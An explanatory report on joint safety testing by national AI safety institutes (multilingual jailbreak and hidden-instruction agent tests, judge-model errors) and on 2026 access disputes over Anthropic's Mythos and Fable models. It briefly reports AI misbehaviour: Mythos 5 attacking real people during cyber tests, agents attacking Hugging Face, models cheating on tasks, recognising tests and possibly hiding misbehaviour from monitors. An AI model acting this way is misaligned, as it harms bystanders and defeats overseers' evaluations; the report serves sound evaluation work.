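In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Their main aim was to learn how to test a model together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions): school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and questions in 14 languages.

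On the maths problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy and the Americans 96.4%, even though both had shown the model the same worked examples. The teams compared their code and found that the gap came from how they limited answer length and extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

The reading test scores were 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the teams deliberately wrote different instructions, and the Americans spent the most time improving theirs. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore move a score by more than nine points without changing the model, so a member with no say in the method has little control over the results.

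The American institute ran the language test alone. Llama did much better in English than in languages with little text available for training, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. Other members gave "input" to the pilot, but Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in analysing the African languages.

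### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the second test, with Japan as co-lead, to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The test ended in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand.

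The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated them from English by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set.

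Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model, the judge, then classified each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or unacceptable. People who spoke the language also classified the answers, and their verdict counted if it differed from the judge's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's; Vij and colleagues keep the models anonymous in the results. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English score. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

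Some large differences don't show in the averages. In Japan's own test of attacks that slip conflicting instructions into a prompt, the attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so an organisation choosing between them for Kenyan users would learn little from their English scores.

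#### What the human judges added

The Kenyan team noticed failures that a simple score would miss. In one case, a model gave some of the steps for an illegal act before stating that it was illegal. In another, a model promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some responses to Kiswahili prompts were in English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

Canada's team found that a test prompt about breaking the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired. A translator who doesn't know the local law could translate such a prompt perfectly without noticing that it no longer describes any wrongdoing.

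The judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 5% or less of Kiswahili answers. A judge can make serious errors even when its disagreement rate is low, because most answers are harmless and easy to judge. In Japan's more detailed results, for example, people judged 81 of one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. It caught only 11 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. The judge never flagged an answer that people accepted, so testers who relied on it alone would have made both models look much safer than they were.

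These results come from one run per language and very few human judges. According to the Japanese team, those judges could also see the model's name and the judge model's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with that verdict.

### Agents in nine languages

The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also lists Japan as a leader, but the joint report doesn't.

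*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in the fraud and leaks strand, in English and eight other languages. Hindi was added to the list of languages, and Cantonese and Malay were removed. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents needed.

The teams tested two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models judged the results, and people again made the final decision. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful request outright, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or complete a harmless task safely. Model A passed about 46% of the time on average across languages, and Model B about 23%.

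These rates are lower than in the second test, but they measure the ability to use tools as well as safety. An agent also failed if it tried a harmless task but couldn't use the tools, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

#### English and Kiswahili compared

Across both models and all tasks, the pass rate was about 40% in English and 35% in Kiswahili. Most of that gap came from openly harmful requests. The table combines the Kenyan team's results with English results that the Japanese team judged.

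| Task | Model A, English | Model A, Kiswahili | Model B, English | Model B, Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request (93 tasks) | 49% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction (38 tasks) | 66% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
| Harmless request that needs care (25 tasks) | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| All 156 tasks | 56% | 51% | 26% | 20% |

Both models refused a smaller share of openly harmful requests in Kiswahili than in English, which an English-only test would not have shown. Model A refused a third in Kiswahili, compared with half in English. Model B refused about one in eight, compared with one in three.

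Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Kiswahili. One possible reason is that an agent that understands a language less well is also worse at following an attacker's instructions in it. If so, that protection would disappear as models got better at Kiswahili.

Different teams judged the English and Kiswahili answers, which may explain some of the difference. The Kenyans also noted that Model B often asked for more information when it should have refused, which counted as a failure but did no immediate harm. Still, the gap between 33% and 13% is too big to be due to chance alone.

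Korea's results point the same way. Its team compared 239 pairs of results on the same tasks in English and Korean. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 pairs, and did the reverse in only nine.

#### Automatic judges and Kiswahili

The judge models did far worse than in the second test. In Kiswahili, one disagreed with the Kenyan team on 37.7% of tasks and the other on 41.6%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest disagreement rates overall.

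Agents' actions are harder to judge than single answers, and the judge models were different, with one officially supporting only English. The organisers had also moved the automatic verdicts to a separate sheet to reduce their influence on people, so some of the close agreement in the second test may have come from people following the automatic judge. Kenya's human judges were essential to the result, because about four in ten Kiswahili verdicts would have been different with an automatic judge alone.

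#### The cybersecurity strand

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, usually ten times each. They then varied settings such as the available tools and the instructions. Most changes made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered most.

On the harder benchmark, one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. In Britain's later test, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A token limit that is ample for a weak model can be far too small for a strong one, so institutes with little compute will fall further behind as models improve.

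### Evidence from outside the Network

Other research supports the general finding that safety is weaker in languages with less training data. Adan and colleagues cite *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models produce more harmful content in such languages. They also cite *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), which documents gaps in safety data for African languages. If most of the examples that teach a model to refuse are in English, it isn't surprising that its refusals are less reliable in Kiswahili.

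But a shortage of training data doesn't fully explain the Network's results. Models did badly on jailbreak tests in Japanese and Korean, even though both languages have plenty of text. Developers may have put less work into safety in those languages.

### Does membership bring influence?

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of the three joint tests and noted what each member did. The table gives the main roles they found, and a dash means they found none.

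| Member | Pilot (2024) | Safeguards test (early 2025) | Agent test (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led, ran models | Led the language strand, ran models | Led the fraud and leaks strand, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Co-led, ran models | Led the cybersecurity strand, ran models | Led the cybersecurity strand, ran models |
| United States | Co-led, ran models | Commented on cybersecurity results | Did not take part |
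| Japan | – | Co-led the language strand, ran models | Judged Japanese answers |
| Australia | – | Ran models in Mandarin | Ran models, added measures |
| France | – | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark, judged French answers | Ran models, wrote tasks |
| South Korea | – | Judged Korean answers | Ran models with other settings |
| EU AI Office | – | Joined discussions | Ran models |
| Canada | – | Judged Cantonese and Farsi answers | Judged Farsi answers |
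| Kenya | – | Judged Kiswahili answers | Wrote tasks, judged Kiswahili answers |

Singapore and Britain had by far the most control. In the second test, members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the guide for human judges, built the tool that calculated the scores and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures.

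Kenya's role grew from judging and analysing Kiswahili answers in the second test to writing tasks in the third, where France was the only other member outside the leadership to write any. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own method. Adan and colleagues also found no record that Kenya is allowed to rerun the tests by itself.

Wealth doesn't explain the pattern well. Canada is rich, has a large public computing programme and is home to Mila, yet there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests. Kenya and Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages, or the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The records don't show whether Kenya wanted a bigger role.

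#### How much compute Kenya would have needed

A shortage of compute probably did not keep Kenya from running the Kiswahili part of the second test. That part required at most 699 prompts for each of two models, which Vij and colleagues describe as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. If answers averaged 500 tokens and a single H100 produced 30 tokens a second, the job would take about six and a half hours and cost about $20. Even with the judge model and a few failed attempts, a very small institute could afford it.

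The cybersecurity strand was much more demanding. Running 119 tasks ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 3 billion tokens for each model, and testing other settings would add to that. A country that can easily afford the language tests may struggle to pay for the cybersecurity ones.

Technical staff probably mattered more than chips in both cases. Australia ran models in the second and third tests before it announced an institute. It used experts from five outside organisations, including the national science agency and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya had four people to translate, judge, write tasks and analyse results.

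#### Other kinds of influence

Members can also influence the Network without leading tests. Canada wrote the Network's 2026 paper on what information evaluators should share, and France wrote one on what to prioritise when resources are short. The principles members agreed on include testing in different languages, the area in which Kenya contributed most. It is hard to know how much Kenya had to do with including it, since Japan, Singapore and others had the same interest.

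Kenya's clearest gain from membership so far is that it helped decide what some of the tests covered. Its fraud tasks became part of an international test, and both papers list its staff as authors. It has much less say over which models the Network tests and how, and there is no record of it having a way to repeat the Kiswahili safety checks when a new model comes out.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each member lead at least one part of a joint test, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models and compute. The Network could try this with the Kiswahili tests at little expense. If Kenya then ran and repeated the tests itself, the Network's division of work had probably kept it from doing so before. If Kenya still left them to Singapore, the more likely reasons would be that it has too few engineers or prefers to specialise.

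## Who could test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

The international network's joint tests relied mostly on open-weight models, which testers can download and keep. Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 stay on servers it controls, and at first Anthropic alone decided who could use them. In June the US government made nationality a condition of access. That shut out researchers who had the skills and money, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

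Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, then Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The two June releases are the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, which makes it more useful to evaluators, but Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

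### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to members of Project Glasswing because of the risk of cyberattacks (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026). Members use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, all of them American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme, so most members probably paid little at first.

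Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepting that the industry needed time to prepare.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

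The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the new members included infrastructure providers from India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Access went to particular organisations, which Anthropic did not name, so headlines about India "joining" the programme are a little misleading. No report lists India's AI safety institute among those organisations.

These criteria make sense for a programme meant to fix software, since a university group that studies deception in language models would not have helped with that work. The first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But safety researchers, American or foreign, could not qualify on the basis of their safety research. Anthropic named safety testers only as one of its priorities for a later expansion. The British institute had tested Mythos Preview under its own agreement with the company, but few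 others had such an agreement.

As a result, very few outsiders could check what Anthropic wrote about the model. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, an article from a French AI news site, points out that no European third party could audit the figures in Anthropic's 244-page safety document on the software flaws the model had found. Outsiders could at least test whether Mythos was as unusual as it seemed. ActuIA reports that eight open-weight models reproduced an attack that had served as evidence of Mythos's superiority. This result provides some information about open models but very little about Mythos's other capabilities.

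### European requests for access

European officials started asking for access within weeks. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, told a conference in Rome that all relevant institutions should have the technology, to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). He also wanted to prevent misuse, so he was not calling for general release.

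Central banks also complained about how Anthropic shared information. ActuIA reports that Anthropic briefed the Federal Reserve, the US Treasury and the Bank of England on the model's risks but gave the European Central Bank no equivalent briefing. The European Central Bank therefore had to warn the eurozone's banks about a model it knew less about than its British and American counterparts did. On 27 April, members of the European Parliament from several parties wrote to the European Commission to demand a European place in Glasswing.

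OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would obtain access to Mythos if necessary once its enforcement powers began in August.

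Anthropic relented after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May and invited ENISA to use Mythos, which would have made it the first EU body with access (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides still had to arrange a secure way for the agency to use the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*), and they had not finished when the US government intervened.

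### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties. Greenberg Traurig describes the move as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

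An administration official told Axios that the government acted because another company had claimed it could get round the safeguards on Mythos, and because Anthropic had not paused the release when the government asked. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes almost all of this. The company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that a demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic agreed that governments should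 be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's case would be easier to assess if the government had published its evidence. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the weakness, but outsiders could check its claim that rival models could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the controls. They called Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over others, including a Chinese model that remained freely available.

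The government may also have had motives other than security. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the directive in the context of a dispute that had been escalating for months, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. But in late June the government also asked OpenAI, which was not part of that dispute, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). The security concern was therefore probably real, even if bad relations with Anthropic explain why the government gave it an order rather than a request.

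OpenAI agreed to the limits. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (CNN) that both the company and the administration considered GPT-5.6 on a par with Mythos.

### Why the rule reached researchers inside the United States

When a company or university in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, American export law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer in Texas counts as exporting them to Brazil. The reasoning is that the engineer could take the knowledge home without customs detecting it.

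Under a related rule on "deemed re-exports", a British laboratory that shares controlled American technology with an Indian colleague in Bristol can be treated as having sent it on to India. The US government's letter lifting the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, lists deemed exports and deemed re-exports among the transfers that no longer needed a licence.

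The directive therefore applied to foreigners in the United States, including students and postdocs at American universities, as well as to people abroad. Researchers who lack resources at home usually move to where they can get them, but under this rule moving to the United States did not give them access to the models. Export law normally exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic described the directive as covering "any foreign national", so it is unclear whether a green card would have helped.

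The rule would also have been hard to follow for a research group with foreign members. Greenberg Traurig warns that a deemed export can happen indirectly, for example when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that sends requests to a controlled model. A university laboratory with one foreign student would have had to keep that student from using any such tool, or stop using the model.

Anthropic had the same problem on a far larger scale. IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans, though the rule was aimed at foreigners.

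The rule's legality is doubtful. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites export experts who told Reuters that its legal basis was shaky, because people use these models remotely and nothing is physically exported. Users of Mythos 5 receive its answers but not its weights. No court ruled on the question before the government withdrew the controls.

*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that some early Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, had kept their access to Mythos Preview despite the shutdown. This may be because the directive named only the two newer models. An organisation that had joined in April could therefore keep working with a very strong model, while one invited in late May had no such access.

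### Britain's request and ENISA's invitation

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Telegraph, citing an unnamed person close to President Trump, reported that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The Next Web and *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) both repeat reports of the refusal, but neither includes an official statement from either government. The evidence for the wording is thin, but a refusal is consistent with the outcome, since Britain got no exemption and regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as everywhere else.

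ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had never had access to Mythos when the ban began, although some accounts say it lost access. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). The ban interrupted the arrangement before access began, so no European tests had to stop, but it delayed the agency by a good part of the summer.

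### How the government lifted the controls

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Chatham House's comment *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation in it was from the United States. For a few days, only Americans could use the model, which had been the directive's aim from the start.

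The government removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

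Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release. None of the reported commitments concerns foreign institutes. The settlement gave the American government earlier and better access and gave Anthropic a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Everyone else had to negotiate access with the company.

### Reactions abroad

Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. These complaints were mostly on behalf of users. A hospital or a bank that loses a model can switch to another with some difficulty, but a researcher who wants to know how Mythos 5 behaves has no substitute for it.

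Chatham House argued that keeping foreign safety institutes away from these models weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis. The American reply would be that each additional organization with a strong hacking model is another place where it could leak or be misused. That is a fair reason to be careful about which institutes get access and how they secure it, but a weaker reason to sort them by country, because a careless American company is a bigger risk than a careful foreign laboratory.

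The national institutes discussed the restrictions in Seoul in July. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports a 13 July interview with Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute. Kim said the American moves had caused unease among the institutes, and that delegates wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier, before taking similar action again. Kim worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

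According to Kim, the delegates asked only for warning, not for guaranteed access or a say in the decision. They probably asked for so little because the institutes have little bargaining power. Even Britain, which has the best-funded institute, had failed to get an exemption a month earlier.

### Mythos 5.1 and the US-first requests

Britain, at least, regained access in July. That month, during the UK institute's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the tests (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The incident gives some support to American caution about who runs these models, but it also led to a public investigation of a serious failure, which would not exist if the institute had remained shut out.

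When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it again limited access to US users, announcing that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic gave access through two schemes, one for defensive security professionals and one, developed with the US government, for life scientists.

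OpenAI again took a different course. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week, according to a government spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 around 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to the French site BDM in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI Act, so its access did not give the AI Office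 a way to evaluate Mythos 5.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" because the companies were American.

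If that is right, the US government had presumably finished with GPT-6 Astra before Britain tested it. The policy would then have delayed British testing but not prevented it, though even a short delay can use up much of the time before a launch.

In October the administration dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters story about another Telegraph report, states that American developers can again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters had no confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

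### The access rules by December 2026

The October reversal is the latest known change. No export control on the Mythos or Fable models is known to be in force, and no published American rule bars foreign institutes or researchers from using them. In practice, access depends on the model and on who requests it.

| Model | General rule | Foreign institutes | Individual foreign researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
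| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Public since 1 July, with safeguards | Open | Open, as ordinary users |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Approved organisations only | UK institute (by July) and ENISA (from September) | Only through an approved organisation |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | US organisations at launch; wider access promised | UK institute and ENISA left out in September; no later access known | None known |
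| OpenAI's restricted releases | Vetted partners, as with GPT-5.6 in June | No standing right; UK institute and ENISA tested GPT-6 Astra | Only through a vetted partner |
| Unreleased models from either company | The developer decides | Early sharing with the UK institute allowed again since October | None known |

The reported reversal applies only to Britain. Institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Kenya had no early-access agreements for the White House to interrupt.

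It is also unclear who chooses the partners. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the members of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). An administration official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts could be true in a sense, since a company whose main product has been shut down by letter may treat a request as mandatory.

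A foreign researcher would find an informal system like this harder to deal with than a formal one. Under a licensing rule, an institute could apply, get any refusal in writing and perhaps appeal. When access depends on phone calls between a company and the White House, the institute may not learn who turned it down.

### What compute and money could not buy

Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. At those prices, ten attempts at the British institute's limit of 100 million tokens each would cost between $25,000 and $125,000, probably nearer the lower figure because agents use far more input tokens than output tokens. ActuIA puts the cost of a full run of ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, at about $36,000. Many university groups could pay that much from a grant, and every state institute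 with a known budget could afford it.

In the spring, access depended on whether an organisation ran critical software or had its own agreement with Anthropic. In June it depended on nationality, as did access to the newest model from September. Money was therefore not the obstacle for most institutes, and compute hardly mattered because the models run on other people's machines.

This is useful evidence for the structural claim, though the June shutdown itself is weaker evidence than a sudden loss of access might be. Anthropic cut off Americans and foreigners together. The gap lasted less than three weeks, and a pause that short mostly delays work. Nobody has published a count of the safety projects that stopped.

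The effect of restricted access is clearer with Mythos 5.1. The British institute had the staff, budget and software to test the model, had tested earlier ones, and clearly wanted to test this one. American organisations got access but the institute did not, so there was no British evaluation before the release. Neither a lack of talent nor different research priorities can explain that. However, this is only one missing evaluation at one institute, in the kind of work that depends most on a developer's permission. The restriction had no measurable effect on institutes that had never tested an unreleased model.

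## Company access schemes for outside researchers and evaluators

Researchers at universities and non-profits have to rely on access schemes that the developers run themselves, whereas a national institute that loses early access to a model can ask its government to complain to Washington. The schemes range from credits for using a public model, which anyone in a supported country can apply for, to workspace inside Anthropic for six people from one Californian non-profit.

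| Route | What outsiders get | Who usually gets it | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Free use of public models, with safeguards on | Academics and independent researchers | The researcher |
| Vetted accounts | Models that refuse less, mainly for cybersecurity | Professionals who prove who they are and what they do | Mostly the user |
| Contracted testing before release | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards or with the model's raw reasoning | A few specialist evaluators | The developer reviews the report first |
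| Embedded assessment | Internal models and records on company premises, sometimes with staff interviews | A handful of teams | The evaluator writes the report and the developer can redact it |

### Credits and vetted accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give researchers credits for their APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. In 2025 OpenAI's scheme offered up to $1,000 in credits per project, valid for a year. Anthropic reserved its credits for work on safety and alignment, while Google's were for academics in a wider range of fields.

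A $1,000 award pays for a lot of black-box work. Adding one more model to Li and colleagues' study of evaluation awareness, for example, would take about 3,700 queries. At an average of 10,000 tokens per query and $5 per million input tokens, they would cost about $190. Agent tests can be much more expensive, and a single long attempt at the British institute's hacking tests with Mythos Preview could cost more than $2,000.

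Applicants for credits have to live where the company offers its service. In 2025 that included most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia, but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia or Iran. A researcher in Accra could apply on much the same terms as one in Ohio. Credits are the most evenly available kind of access, but they don't let researchers do anything a paying customer can't.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let security professionals apply for vetted accounts with models that refuse fewer hacking requests. Neither company appears to offer an equivalent for people who study AI systems, even though Anthropic's Fable 5 also has filters that block some requests about AI research.

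### The case against black-box audits

Researchers criticised company-provided access well before the current schemes existed. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) argued that ordinary APIs were too limited for much safety research and proposed research APIs with more ways to sample from a model, fine-tune it and examine its internals.

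Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs to a model. An auditor with only that access has to guess which inputs will make the model fail, and can't conclude from a clean result that none will. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for bad inputs, or fine-tune the model to check whether it has a dangerous ability that is hidden but easy to bring out. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, code and training data, and suggested limiting leaks through secure APIs, supervised rooms on the developer's premises and legal agreements.

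Since then, models have become good at recognising when they are being tested, so a black-box test that finds no problems is even less reassuring. Developers now provide much of what Casper and colleagues asked for, including models' raw reasoning, versions without safeguards and on-site workspace, but only to a few evaluators.

### Testing under contract

Since GPT-4, developers have paid or invited outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the usual terms. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI offers them payment, API credits or both, regardless of what they find. By default, they get a version close to the public one. When a test needs more access, OpenAI provides it, for example through a "helpful-only" model that answers any request.

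OpenAI reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract extracts it has published, a model's outputs are confidential if the model is still unreleased when the evaluator plans to publish, even if the evaluator produced those outputs. So if an evaluator's tests persuaded OpenAI to cancel a release, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone why.

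METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the evaluator that appears most often in these arrangements. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the raw reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

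METR could still conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because OpenAI had shared other test scores. But it could not determine whether later models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. METR thinks evaluators cannot check this in an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR also discloses in the report that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. OpenAI did not use this right to change any conclusions, but METR says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

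Google has published less about its arrangements, so they are harder to describe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that Google, like Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. Each company received a private report and decided which of its private information METR could include in the public report.

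Evaluators may not want a developer to see their questions, and Google is also working on this problem. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on tests in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect such tests to matter most in cybersecurity and when governments do the testing.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research explains the purpose in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The behaviour behind the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer arose long before the model was finished, so an evaluator who sees only the final version will miss such problems.

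METR had already tried a very short version of this kind of access. Two METR employees and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, which BeSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

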